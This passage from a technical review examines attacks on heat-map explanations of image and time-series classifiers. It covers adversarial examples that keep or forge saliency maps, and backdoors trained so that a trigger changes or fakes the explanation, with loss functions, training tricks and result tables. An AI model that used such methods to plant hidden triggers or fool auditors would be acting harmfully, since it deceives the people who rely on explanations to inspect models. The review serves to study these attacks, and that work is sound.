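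The random targets mainly confirm that the two outputs can move independently, so they don't establish the cause on their own. A rough count makes the proposed cause more plausible. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values that the attacker can adjust. A CAM map for ResNet-50 has only 7 × 7 = 49 cells before enlargement, so producing a particular class and map means meeting about 50 conditions. A gradient saliency map has a separate score for each of 50,176 pixels, which gives the attacker far more to control, and ADV² gained least on this method. The count ignores the limit on perturbation size and the relationship between neighbouring scores, so it can't be used to predict how well an attack will do.

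Better evidence comes from mapping attacked images with a method the attacker did not target. If all four methods captured the same thing, an image with a normal CAM map should also have a normal MASK map. The table shows each map's distance from the clean map on ResNet-50, with one column per attack.

| Map computed with | PGD | Attack on gradient saliency | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS |
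|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

Most attacks left the other methods' maps about as abnormal as PGD did. Images aimed at MASK made the RTS maps far more abnormal, with a distance of 0.74 against 0.22 for PGD. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transfer between methods is low. That is mostly fair, but attacks on CAM partly transferred, with distances of 0.18 for MASK and 0.13 for RTS, against 0.28 and 0.22 for PGD. Low transfer also doesn't show that an attacker would fail against several methods at once, since each of these attacks was optimized against only one.

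### What integrated gradients guarantees

Gradient maps were the hardest to keep normal, and *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023), a follow-up in which the attacker can't see inside the model, also found them harder to deceive than CAM. Zhang and colleagues suggest a reason. The attack changes the prediction by following the gradient, and it is difficult to do that while leaving the gradient map intact. They support the idea with a proposition about integrated gradients, which says that the change in the prediction can't exceed the change in the explanation. With $r$ for the heat map of the clean image $x$ and $\hat{r}$ for that of the attacked image $\hat{x}$, the claim is

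$$f(\hat{x}) - f(x) \;\le\; \|\hat{r} - r\|_1$$

where $f$ is the probability of one class and the right-hand side adds up the absolute changes in all the importance scores.

The proof relies on completeness, the property that integrated gradients scores always add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the reference. Zhang and colleagues compute one map for the attacked image $\hat{x}$, with the clean image $x$ as the reference. Its scores add up to $f(\hat{x}) - f(x)$, so this difference can't exceed the sum of their absolute values. The proof's weakness is that it uses this map, which an analyst never computes, in place of the difference between two maps that share an ordinary reference. The two generally aren't equal.

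The inequality nevertheless holds for the maps an analyst would compute. For any shared reference $x'$, completeness gives $\sum_i r_i = f(x) - f(x')$ and $\sum_i \hat{r}_i = f(\hat{x}) - f(x')$. Subtracting one from the other removes the reference:

$$f(\hat{x}) - f(x) = \sum_i (\hat{r}_i - r_i) \;\le\; \sum_i |\hat{r}_i - r_i|$$

If an attack raises the probability of a class from 0.1 to 0.9, the importance scores for that class must therefore change by at least 0.8 in total. Plain gradients are not restricted in this way.

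The inequality is much less useful for detecting attacks, because the total relevance doesn't determine how it is spread across features. Suppose a model with two features outputs 0 at the reference, and the clean map is (0.1, 0). After the attack, the map could be (0.1, 0.8), which looks completely different, or (0.9, 0). Both satisfy the inequality. Software often rescales each map before displaying it, and rescaling to a maximum of 1 makes (0.9, 0) identical to the clean map. Dropping the signs can also hide a change. If the output at the reference is 0.5, the scores could change from (−0.4, 0) to (0.4, 0), and a display of absolute values would look the same.

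The inequality also applies only when both maps are for the same class, whereas an analyst normally sees the map for the class the model predicts. For example, a ten-class model might give every class a probability of 0.1 at the reference, then classify a clean photograph as "dog" and the attacked version as "automobile", each with probability 0.99. The scores in each map would add up to 0.89, so completeness would allow the two maps to be identical.

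Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out effective attacks, since the change needed to flip a prediction may be far smaller than the change in the map that would reveal the attack. In a two-class problem, moving a probability from 0.49 to 0.51 is enough to flip the prediction. But they go too far when they extend the argument to other gradient-based methods because they consider these fundamentally equivalent. The flat-ended curve in the three-input model is a counterexample for plain gradients, because the score rises by 5 while the gradient map stays the same.

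Nor does the inequality protect an analyst from an attacker who wants to keep the prediction and change the map. A large change in the prediction requires a change in the map, but the map can change a lot while the prediction stays the same. This is easy to arrange when two features carry the same information. Suppose the trigger makes the three-input model use $x_2$ in place of $x_1$:

$$f(x_1, x_2, t) = 2(1 - t)x_1 + 2t\,x_2$$

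At the earlier input, the trigger moves the score from 1.000 to 1.0006. Integrated gradients gives the clean input the map (1, 0, 0) and the triggered input about (0.5, 0.5, 0), moving half of the relevance to $x_2$. The triggered model does use $x_2$, so the map isn't exactly fake, but it would still surprise anyone who expected the prediction to depend only on $x_1$.

Experiments on images confirm that integrated-gradients maps can change with little effect on the prediction. *eXIAA* (2025) alters ImageNet photographs using images from the runner-up class, and measures the effect on gradient saliency, integrated gradients and a variant of SHAP. The model's confidence changed by less than 5% on average, except at the highest attack strengths, where the average change exceeded 10%. The attack worked better on transformers than on convolutional networks.

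### Joint attacks on newer models

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and use attention weights to pass information between them. They had a reputation for resisting adversarial examples better than convolutional networks, particularly when paired with an explanation method. Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation* with AdViT, an attack with the same two-part objective as ADV². They connected the classification layer to the output of every transformer block, so that the attack could push towards a wrong class at all depths without changing the model's weights.

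Every attack with full access to the model succeeded in tests on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, nine transformers and two explanation methods designed for transformers. The overlap between attacked and clean explanation maps was above 0.8. The attacker only had to make the model predict any wrong class, which is easier than making it predict a randomly chosen class, as in the ADV² experiments. Average confidence in the wrong class ranged from 0.65 to 0.98 with one explanation method and from 0.36 to 0.95 with the other.

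Abdukhamidov and colleagues also attacked models whose internals they treated as unknown. They computed adversarial examples on a transformer they had access to, then refined them with a genetic algorithm that only queries the target model. They report a 100% success rate for this setting too in the abstract, but their detailed results range from 82% to 100% depending on the pair of models. Against four publicly available models queried over the internet, the success rate was 22–47% without the refinement and 73–100% with it, at about 200 queries per image. An attacker therefore doesn't need the parameters to change a model's prediction and its explanation separately, though having them makes the attack more reliable.

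A-SAGE, the attack Zheng, Li and Liu present in *Manipulating the Mind's Eye*, replaces the clean map instead of keeping it as AdViT does. It identifies the patches that matter most for the correct classification, then lowers their relevance and raises that of the background. A further term spreads the transformer's attention weights more evenly. In one example, a transformer classifies a cup of espresso as eggnog and the heat map moves to the white froth, which looks like a reason for the mistake.

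ADV² had already produced wrong predictions with chosen maps when Zheng and colleagues described their attack as the first to change a prediction and forge a plausible explanation for it. Their evidence that the explanations are plausible is also weak. The similarity between clean and attacked maps is close to zero, which shows that the maps changed, but a meaningless map would score just as low. The evidence that the maps fit the wrong class consists of selected pictures. The published algorithm also shapes the relevance map for the correct class, while an analyst would look at the map for the class the model predicted.

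Adversarial examples that Zheng and colleagues computed on one transformer fooled other transformers 76% of the time on average when the attack targeted only the prediction, and 83% when it also disrupted the attention and the relevance map. Changing the prediction and disrupting the map may therefore help each other if the attacker accepts any abnormal map. The conflict that Zhang and colleagues describe arises when the attacker wants to change the prediction but keep the original map.

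Joint attacks also work on time series, such as electrocardiograms. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, made a classifier change its diagnosis of a heartbeat recording from normal to abnormal while the heat map highlighted a stretch of the signal that the attacker had picked. They also proved that a careless attack will spoil its own heat map. Let the target explanation cover a small set Ω of the $d$ input values. If the attacker takes one step of size ε on every value to change the class, without regard to the map, then under certain technical conditions the relevance outside Ω satisfies

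$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \notin \Omega} |\hat{r}_i|\Big] \;\ge\; c\,\varepsilon\,(d - |\Omega|)$$

for a constant $c$ that doesn't depend on $d$. Each value outside the target region gains only a little relevance, but the total grows with the length of the recording, and the map becomes diffuse. A large number of inputs thus gives an attacker more freedom and also more places where an unplanned change can show. Wang and colleagues get around this by changing only a few short, connected segments and by adjusting their frequencies, which keeps the altered signal smooth.

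The same approach has been applied to models that combine images and text. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) steers the heat maps of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, towards chosen targets without changing its predictions, using only partial knowledge of the system. *JECA^2* (2026) attacks models that detect doctored photographs and explain their verdicts in words. The attack is designed to flip the verdict and move the Grad-CAM map from the doctored region to an untouched one, which should make the written explanation describe authentic-looking parts of the picture.

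### One perturbation for many images

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for every input. For a model without a backdoor, the closest equivalent of a trigger is a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern of faint noise that changes the prediction for most images. Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, looked for universal perturbations that also keep the heat maps normal.

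They trained a separate network, the generator, to turn random noise into such a pattern. Its loss has a part for the prediction and a part for the map:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}},\, \delta\} + \lambda\, \|h(x + n;\theta) - h(x;\theta)\|_2$$

where $n$ is the perturbation. Once the prediction loss has fallen to the threshold δ, the first term stops changing and the training works only on the heat map. Without this cut-off, the generator would keep strengthening the wrong prediction, and the perturbation would become more visible in the map.

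The resulting patterns changed the predictions for 76–85% of ImageNet test images, about as many as UAP and GUAP, two earlier kinds of universal perturbation that ignore heat maps. The gain in map similarity was modest. The table gives the overlap (intersection over union) between clean and perturbed maps for DenseNet121 on ImageNet. For the joint attack, it shows the better of two generators.

| Explanation method | UAP | GUAP | Joint attack |
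|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| RTS | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Ning and colleagues write that people can't tell the perturbed maps from the clean ones. That is hard to believe for Grad-CAM, where the two maps share only half of their combined marked area. Even UAP, which doesn't try to control the map, would count as plausible on CAM under the 0.5 cut-off that Zhang and colleagues used. Results were somewhat better on chest X-rays, where the overlap for RTS rose from 0.72 to 0.85. Ning and colleagues didn't test plain gradient maps because they considered them too unclear to compare.

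When the model is fixed, a single pattern can change most predictions but controls the explanation maps only loosely. The pattern has to work on thousands of different images, and the attacker can exploit only weaknesses the model already has. An attacker who controls training can instead choose the pattern first and then adjust the model's parameters until the pattern has the desired effect, as Noppel did with the square target.

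## Triggers that change the explanation and leave the prediction alone

The simplest explanation backdoor is a prediction-preserving attack, in which the trigger changes only the heat map. In *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023) train it with a loss function that they also use for dual and explanation-preserving attacks, changing only the labels and target maps.

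### How the attacker trains the backdoor

The attacker takes an honestly trained model with parameters $\theta_{\text{orig}}$ and fine-tunes it on a mixture of clean and triggered images. In the experiments of Noppel and colleagues, half of the images carry the trigger. All images keep their correct labels, because the predictions should not change. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the loss is

$$L(x, y;\theta) = (1-\lambda)\, L_{CE}(x, y;\theta) + \lambda\, \text{dsim}\big(h(x;\theta),\, r_x\big)$$

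The first term contains the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class. The second contains the dissimilarity, either MSE or DSSIM, between the model's current heat map and the map $r_x$ that the attacker wants for this image:

$$r_x = \begin{cases} h(x;\theta_{\text{orig}}) & \text{if } x \text{ is clean} \\ \tilde r & \text{if } x \text{ carries the trigger} \end{cases}$$

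Here $\tilde r$ is the target explanation, such as a bright square. The attacker also fine-tunes on clean images so that they keep their usual explanation maps. If fine-tuning used only triggered images, a model that produced the square as its explanation for every image would have an equally low loss.

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the label and the map. Suppose λ is 0.5, the model gives a triggered image's correct class a probability of 0.9, and the MSE between the image's map and the square is 1.5. The cross-entropy is 0.105, so the label contributes 0.053 to the loss and the map contributes 0.75, and fine-tuning will mostly change the map. Once the MSE has fallen to 0.05, the map contributes 0.025 and the label matters more. Noppel and colleagues chose λ and the learning rate for each attack by trying many combinations.

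To reduce this loss, the attacker has to know how the heat map changes with the parameters. A Simple Gradients map is already a derivative, so the attacker needs a second one, $\partial^2 f_\theta(x)/\partial x\,\partial\theta$. ReLUs cause the same trouble here as they did for Zhang and colleagues' adversarial examples. Take a single unit $f(x) = v \cdot s(wx + b)$ with activation function $s$. The gradient map shows the slope $v w\, s'(wx+b)$, and a small change in the bias $b$ alters that slope at the rate

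$$\frac{\partial}{\partial b}\, v w\, s'(wx+b) = v w\, s''(wx+b)$$

For a ReLU, $s''$ is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. The training signal for $b$ is therefore zero, even though a large enough change in $b$ could switch the unit on and raise the slope from 0 to $vw$. The weight $w$ still gets some signal because it also appears outside $s'$, but that signal doesn't indicate which units to switch on or off.

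During fine-tuning, Noppel and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus:

$$\text{softplus}(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta x}\big)$$

At β = 8, the value they use, softplus differs from a ReLU by 0.087 at zero and by less than 0.0001 beyond −1 and 1. Its second derivative is 2 at zero, so the biases now receive a training signal. After training, they put the ReLUs back so that the victim gets the expected architecture. All the published results come from this restored ReLU network, so they include any error caused by swapping the activations.

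### Who built the first one

Viering and colleagues built the first backdoor of this kind in 2019, by hand instead of by training. It detects a smiley sticker with a single filter whose weights are the sticker's pixel values, shifted to average zero. The filter outputs 0.0001 for an exact copy of the sticker and a negative number for almost anything else, and a ReLU sets negative outputs to zero. The network then multiplies the result by a billion so that the sticker dominates the Grad-CAM map. On images with digitally inserted stickers, the maps matched the intended ones almost perfectly. But the detector has so little margin that a printed sticker photographed at an angle would probably not activate it.

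Viering and colleagues also showed that tests of a model's outputs can't rule out manipulated maps. For another of their networks, the Grad-CAM map is a smiley for every picture, but in theory the network gives exactly the same scores as the original. Grad-CAM thus violates implementation invariance, the principle that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same explanation.

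They considered the extra branch the main weakness of their method, because anyone who inspects the code or a diagram of the network can see it. They expected an attacker could do without the branch, since deep networks have many redundant weights that could serve the same purpose.

Fang and Choromanska confirmed this in a 2020 workshop paper by training the backdoor into an unchanged architecture. A much longer version, *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (AAAI 2022), presents the attack as the first backdoor against an interpretation system and doesn't cite Viering and colleagues. In the 2026 dissertation, Noppel credits Viering and colleagues with the first explanation backdoor and notes that they changed the architecture. That attribution seems right, since they were the first to make a heat map depend on a trigger. Fang and Choromanska were the first to do so by training,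 the method that later attacks use.

In 2023, Noppel and colleagues called the workshop paper a preliminary variant of their own single-trigger attack and said they had significantly surpassed it. That comparison doesn't cover the AAAI version, which adds tests of several defences and an attack on three explanation methods at once. The two groups also used different images, triggers and measures of success, so their results don't show whose attack is stronger.

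### A photo filter and moiré stripes

Fang and Choromanska use separate losses for clean and triggered images:

$$L_{\text{clean}} = \frac{\beta L_c + \alpha L_s}{\alpha + \beta + 1}, \qquad L_{\text{triggered}} = \frac{\beta L_c + L_p}{\alpha + \beta + 1}$$

$L_c$ is the cross-entropy, and $L_s$ is the mean squared error between the current map and the original model's map. $L_p$ changes the map when the trigger is present. This objective is nearly the same as the one above, but the map term can have different weights on clean and triggered images. In the attack on Grad-CAM maps of the network VGG19, α was 10 and β was 0.2. The map term therefore had 50 times the label term's weight on clean images (equivalent to λ = 0.98) and five times its weight on triggered images (λ = 0.83).

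In the targeted attack, $L_p$ is the mean squared error to a map with ones along the image border and zeros inside, since the border is unlikely to contain the object. The loss for the non-targeted attack is

$$L_p = \sum_{(u,v) \in J} I_{u,v}(x)^2$$

where $I_{u,v}(x)$ is the current score at position $(u,v)$ and $J$ holds the $k$ positions that scored highest with the original model. In the experiments, $k$ was between 3 and 10.

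The bird experiments used photographs of 200 species and two networks, VGG19 and ResNet50. Their trigger was "Nashville", a popular photo filter that alters the colours of the whole picture. The chest X-ray experiments used a DenseNet121 network that predicted 14 diseases, with the moiré pattern as the trigger. Both triggers look harmless because they occur in ordinary images. But this is also a drawback for the attacker, because someone may accidentally set off the backdoor by using the filter or photographing a screen.

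Fang and Choromanska attacked Grad-CAM, plain gradients and VisualBackProp. VisualBackProp doesn't use gradients; it combines the network's averaged activation maps layer by layer, from the last convolutional layer back to the image. The researchers had difficulty training on full-size maps from plain gradients and VisualBackProp, so they averaged these maps over blocks of 16 × 16 or 32 × 32 pixels. With the larger blocks, a 224 × 224 image has a map of only 7 × 7 cells, and a border one cell wide covers 24 of the 49.

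The table gives the share of triggered images whose maps counted as fooled. The last two columns are for the targeted attack and show accuracy for the birds and AUROC for the X-rays. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random image with a disease above a random image without it, here averaged over the 14 diseases.

| Model | Method attacked | Fooled, targeted | Fooled, non-targeted | Performance, clean | Performance, triggered |
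|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, birds | none | – | – | 80.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG19, birds | Grad-CAM | 99.5% | 98.1% | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| VGG19, birds | Plain gradients | 79.1% | 59.6% | 73.3% | 71.2% |
| VGG19, birds | VisualBackProp | 99.7% | 96.4% | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| ResNet50, birds | none | – | – | 81.7% | 78.6% |
| ResNet50, birds | Grad-CAM | 99.8% | 99.7% | 82.3% | 77.2% |
| ResNet50, birds | Plain gradients | 43.5% | 47.1% | 77.7% | 75.9% |
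| ResNet50, birds | VisualBackProp | 99.9% | 77.3% | 81.4% | 78.1% |
| DenseNet121, X-rays | none | – | – | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| DenseNet121, X-rays | Grad-CAM | 83.7% | 88.0% | 0.837 | 0.820 |
| DenseNet121, X-rays | Plain gradients | 75.0% | 63.1% | 0.822 | 0.810 |
| DenseNet121, X-rays | VisualBackProp | 94.0% | 99.2% | 0.836 | 0.825 |

Grad-CAM was easy to fool. On VGG19, the targeted attack fooled 99.5% of the maps and lowered accuracy on clean photographs by only 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy on filtered photographs was 73.7%, but the original network reaches only 76.1% on them, so the filter itself causes most of the drop. The attack on plain gradients fooled 79.1% of the maps and lowered clean accuracy by more than seven points, which a buyer who knew the network's expected accuracy might notice. On ResNet50, the gradient attack failed on more than half of the images.

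The fooled percentages depend on thresholds that Fang and Choromanska set by eye, separately for each network and method, by watching how the maps changed during training. For the targeted attacks, the thresholds are mean squared errors between 0.2 and 0.3, which is generous. A map with a score of 0.5 everywhere has an error of exactly 0.25 against any target made of ones and zeros, so at a threshold of 0.3 an almost uniform map could count as fooled without showing a border. This casts some doubt on the high VisualBackProp figures for VGG19 and the X-rays, which use that threshold. It also makes the attack's result for gradients on ResNet50 look worse, because most of the maps failed to meet even this threshold.

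Their check on clean images is weak for a similar reason. They report that over 90% of clean images had correct maps, but "correct" only means that the map did not count as fooled, so a map could change a lot from the original and still pass. The sample pictures, in which the clean maps highlight the bird, are better evidence.

Fang and Choromanska also trained models to fool all three methods at once, by adding up a loss for each. The results suggest that plain gradients are easier to attack than the table implies. On ResNet50, the joint attack fooled 95.7% of the gradient maps, compared with 43.5% for the attack on gradients alone. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 80.1% compared with 77.7%. Since a model that fools all three methods also fools gradients, the attack on gradients alone could have done much better, and its training settings were probably poor. The joint attack fooled more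 gradient maps in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the targeted attack on VGG19, where the share fell from 79.1% to 53.7%. Standard backdoor detectors did little against any of these models, because most detectors are designed to find forced misclassifications.

The credit-default model shows that the attack isn't limited to images. An applicant needs no technical skill to enter its trigger, the two "unknown" answers, and some would do so unknowingly. But Fang and Choromanska offer this case as an illustration and give no success rate for it. The trigger also overwrites two features the model might have used, so some importance could shift to the others, including sex, even in a model without a backdoor. Running the same forms through such a model would show how much of the shift the backdoor causes.

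### One trigger and four triggers on CIFAR-10

Noppel and colleagues used much smaller pictures, the 32 × 32 pixel photographs in CIFAR-10. They argue that low resolution makes the attack harder. Their trigger was the white square with a black border, 4 × 4 pixels in the bottom-right corner, and the target explanation was also a square. They trained a separate model for each explanation method and each measure of dissimilarity. The unmodified network was 91.9% accurate.

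| Measure | Method attacked | Accuracy, clean | Map dissimilarity, clean | Accuracy, triggered | Map dissimilarity, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | Simple Gradients | 91.7% | 0.603 | 81.6% | 0.120 |
| MSE | Grad-CAM | 91.6% | 0.097 | 89.3% | 0.043 |
| MSE | Relevance-CAM | 91.3% | 0.114 | 88.8% | 0.057 |
| DSSIM | Simple Gradients | 91.8% | 0.248 | 87.0% | 0.086 |
| DSSIM | Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 0.063 | 88.4% | 0.055 |
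| DSSIM | Relevance-CAM | 91.0% | 0.105 | 89.0% | 0.035 |

The dissimilarity is the distance to the original model's maps on clean images and to the square on triggered images. The MSE values are easier to read as correlations, using MSE = 2(1 − ρ). For Grad-CAM, the correlation was about 0.95 between the clean maps and the original model's maps, and about 0.98 between the triggered maps and the square.

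Simple Gradients was again the hardest method to attack. This time the triggered maps did show the square, with a correlation of roughly 0.94, but accuracy on triggered images fell by ten points and the clean maps had a correlation of only about 0.7 with the originals. A victim without a reference model can't see the change in the clean maps, and it is unclear how suspicious the change would look to a victim who has one, because the gradient maps of two honestly trained networks may differ by a similar amount.

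The attack preserves predictions only approximately. With Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, accuracy on triggered images was about three points below that of the untouched network on clean ones. With Simple Gradients, the drop was ten points. The patch covers a corner of the picture, which could explain part of the three-point drop, but it can't be the main reason for the larger one because the patch was the same. A more likely reason is a conflict between the two terms of the training loss. For a gradient map to show only the square, the predicted class's score must react strongly to small changes there and hardly at all to changes in the object, which contains the evidence for the class. Training with DSSIM instead of MSE halved the ten-point drop to about five.

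Averages can hide failures, so Noppel also reports the 95th percentile of the MSE on triggered images. It was 0.191 for Simple Gradients, 0.050 for Grad-CAM and 0.248 for Relevance-CAM, so at least 95% of the maps for each method had a correlation of about 0.88 or more with the square. For Grad-CAM, however, the standard deviation was 0.12. Since 95% of the images had an MSE of 0.050 or less, some of the rest must be very far from the target, so the attack occasionally fails completely.

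A single model can also hold several backdoors. Noppel and colleagues divided the triggered images into four groups and marked each group with a different symbol in the top-left corner, drawn with lines one pixel wide. The symbols were a pink square, a green triangle, a red circle and a blue cross. They trained the model to produce a different shape as the heat map for each symbol, using the same loss but with four target explanations instead of one.

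With MSE as the measure, all four triggers worked for all three methods. Average errors ranged from 0.037 to 0.131 for Grad-CAM, from 0.071 to 0.171 for Relevance-CAM and from 0.183 to 0.245 for Simple Gradients. Clean accuracy stayed above 91%, while accuracy on triggered images was between 84.6% and 88.3%. For Grad-CAM, accuracy on triggered images was 86–87%, down from 89.3% with a single trigger.

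When Noppel and colleagues trained their attack against Simple Gradients with DSSIM, the triggered maps had almost no structural similarity to the target. Their dissimilarities were 0.486 to 0.504, where 0.5 means no similarity. The model classified about 91% of triggered images correctly and its clean maps were unusually close to the originals, as one would expect if it had hardly learned the backdoor. Noppel and colleagues judge from the sample maps that the attack works nearly flawlessly, but this result is a clear exception.

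The same combination failed on a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes, even with a single trigger. The dissimilarity was 0.497, although Noppel and colleagues write that the backdoor reliably deceives all three methods. The backdoor worked in the other five cases, and accuracy on triggered signs was at least 96.1%, against 98.4% for the untouched network. The failures probably reflect unlucky training settings, since DSSIM worked against Simple Gradients on CIFAR-10 with one trigger and MSE worked with four.

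An attacker can also use a prediction-preserving backdoor to hide a separate attack. In one experiment, Noppel and colleagues turned pictures of dogs into adversarial examples with projected gradient descent and used the trigger to forge the Grad-CAM map. The perturbation succeeded on 70.3% of the pictures without the trigger and on 65.7% when they added the trigger afterwards. When they inserted the trigger first and left its pixels unchanged while computing the perturbation, it succeeded on 68.3% and the forged maps were better. They didn't pursue the idea further in that paper, noting that an attacker who can install this backdoor could just as well train the model to change the prediction.

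### Locks and ownership marks

The owner of a model may also want to control its heat maps. Viering and colleagues suggested that a company could distribute a model that works normally but whose heat maps don't reveal how it reaches its predictions. Fang and Choromanska built on this idea by swapping their two losses, so that the heat map is right only on images with the trigger, which serves as a key.

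The lock worked well for Grad-CAM on the bird photographs. In the targeted version on VGG19, 98.1% of the maps were wrong without the key, and 99.8% counted as correct with it. But accuracy on images without the key fell from 80.6% to 75.8%. On images with the key it was 78.3%, slightly better than the original network's 76.1% on filtered photographs. Plain gradients were harder to lock. Only 45–66% of their maps were wrong without the key, so an unauthorised user would often get a usable one. Locking all three methods together raised that share to more than 90% for the targeted version.

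The lock has obvious security gaps. A popular photo filter is easy to guess, although the owner could choose a less common pattern. The training also covers only the explanation methods the owner included. Because the predictions remain accurate without the key, a user could run a black-box method such as LIME and might learn much of what the lock was meant to hide.

An owner can mark a model by linking a secret input to a chosen explanation, then use that link to prove where the model came from. Owners usually use an ordinary backdoor instead. They train the model to misclassify some secret inputs, and a suspect model that makes the same mistakes is probably a copy. In *Explanation as a Watermark*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of mark is harmful, because anyone who discovers the trigger can force wrong predictions. They also argue that it is ambiguous, because every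 network misclassifies some inputs, and a thief can present a few of these as their own mark.

Their solution is to leave the predictions correct and store the mark in the explanation of the secret inputs. The mark is a string of $k$ bits, each either −1 or 1. During training, the owner adds a term to the loss that pushes the importance scores of a secret input towards the signs in this string. To read the mark from a suspect model, the owner

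1. makes many copies of the secret input, each with randomly chosen parts masked;
2. sends the copies to the model and measures how well each output agrees with the correct answer;
3. fits a linear model that predicts this agreement from the masks, as LIME does;
4. keeps only the signs of the fitted weights, so that a weight of 0.3 becomes 1 and one of −0.8 becomes −1.

The owner then compares the resulting string with the mark. The owner needs only the model's output probabilities for this procedure, which is useful because someone who steals a model will usually offer it as an online service and keep the parameters private. The procedure also works for text, with masked words in place of masked image regions. Shao and colleagues report that the marks withstand removal attempts, including further training and pruning, which deletes some of the network's weights.

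A string of bits is much harder to match by luck than a few misclassifications. If the signs from an unrelated model were like coin tosses, they would match a 64-bit mark about once in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ attempts. But attacks such as ADV² can produce a chosen map on a model that nobody has manipulated, so a thief might search for an input whose explanation encodes the thief's own mark. To settle a dispute over ownership, the owner would need to show that the secret inputs and the mark existed before the model was released, for instance by depositing both with a trusted third party.

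*StealthMark* (2026) applies the idea to medical segmentation models, which label every pixel of a scan, for example as tumour or healthy tissue. The owner first checks whether the trigger is present, then runs LIME and converts its importance scores to zeros and ones. These form a QR code that an ordinary QR reader can scan.

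## Triggers that change the prediction and point to false evidence

In a dual attack, the trigger makes the model predict the attacker's chosen class and makes the heat map highlight something that played no part in the decision. An analyst who asks why the model labelled a dog "automobile" therefore sees a heat map that points away from the trigger. The attacker uses the same training loss as in a prediction-preserving attack, but labels every triggered training image with the target class instead of its true class.

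### Three false maps on CIFAR-10

Noppel and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with "automobile" as the target class and three target explanations. The first was the bright square from their earlier experiment. The second was a pattern of blurry blotches, made by enlarging one fixed 8 × 8 grid of random values to the size of the image. The third was the inverse of the normal explanation map, which differs for every image. They trained 18 models, one for each combination of target explanation, explanation method and dissimilarity measure.

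Every model assigned at least 99.4% of the triggered images from other classes to "automobile". Accuracy on clean images was between 91.0% and 92.1%, compared with 91.9% for the untouched network. The table shows how much the maps differed from the ones the attacker wanted. The DSSIM figures come from the models trained with that measure.

| Target explanation | Method attacked | Clean maps, MSE | Triggered maps, MSE | Triggered maps, DSSIM |
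|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Simple Gradients | 0.502 | 0.031 | 0.068 |
| Square | Grad-CAM | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| Square | Relevance-CAM | 0.048 | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| Random pattern | Simple Gradients | 0.575 | 0.091 | 0.035 |
| Random pattern | Grad-CAM | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random pattern | Relevance-CAM | 0.058 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Inverse | Simple Gradients | 0.629 | 1.042 | 0.498 |
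| Inverse | Grad-CAM | 0.101 | 1.149 | 0.104 |
| Inverse | Relevance-CAM | 0.112 | 1.164 | 0.135 |

The maps reproduced the square more accurately here than in the prediction-preserving attack, where the MSE was 0.120 for Simple Gradients and 0.043 for Grad-CAM. Forcing the class as well seems to make the attack easier. A prediction-preserving model still has to recognise the object in a triggered picture while its map ignores that object. In a dual attack with a fixed target, the class and the map are the same for every triggered picture, so the network can ignore the object.

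Results on the German traffic signs fit this account. With "30 km/h" as the target class and the square as the target explanation, the attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of triggered signs. Training against Simple Gradients with DSSIM, which had failed completely when the prediction was supposed to stay the same, gave a dissimilarity of 0.072. Accuracy on clean signs was somewhat lower, at 95.9–97.7% compared with 98.4% for the untouched network.

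Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM reproduced the random pattern almost perfectly but never got closer than 0.028 to the square. Both methods compute an 8 × 8 grid and enlarge it, which blurs sharp edges. Noppel points out that the random pattern had gone through the same enlargement, so these methods could match it exactly.

The MSE values for the inverse are hard to interpret. Read as correlations, 1.149 and 1.164 would mean that the maps matched their targets poorly, at a little over 0.4. Yet Noppel and colleagues judge from the pictures that the attack works well for Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, and the low DSSIM values support them. They attribute the high MSE to the large area that changes. A constant offset may be a better explanation. They define the inverse as $1 - h$, and if they applied this formula to maps already rescaled to a mean of 0, the targets had a mean of 1. Even a perfectly inverted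 map would then be off by 1 at every point on average:

$$\text{MSE}(r,\, 1 - h) = 1 + 2(1 - \rho)$$

where ρ is the correlation between the forged map $r$ and the inverted map. For Grad-CAM this gives a correlation of about 0.93, which would fit the pictures. The formula doesn't apply to Simple Gradients, whose maps don't have a mean of 0 after the largest colour value is taken.

### Why plain gradients resist large smooth targets

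The attack on Simple Gradients clearly failed when the target was the inverse. With DSSIM, the model put every triggered image in the automobile class, but the triggered maps had almost no structural similarity to their targets, so the attack was little more than an ordinary backdoor.

Noppel and colleagues explain that a gradient map consists of isolated bright points, which makes it difficult to highlight a large continuous region. A Grad-CAM map of a CIFAR-10 image has only 64 cells, and enlarging it to the size of the image makes it smooth whatever values they hold. Simple Gradients scores each of the 1,024 pixels separately, so a smooth bright area appears only if the network is about equally sensitive to every pixel in it. The hardest map to produce is the inverse of the normal one. A normal gradient map is dark almost everywhere, so its inverse is bright almost everywhere, with dark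 points in different places for each image.

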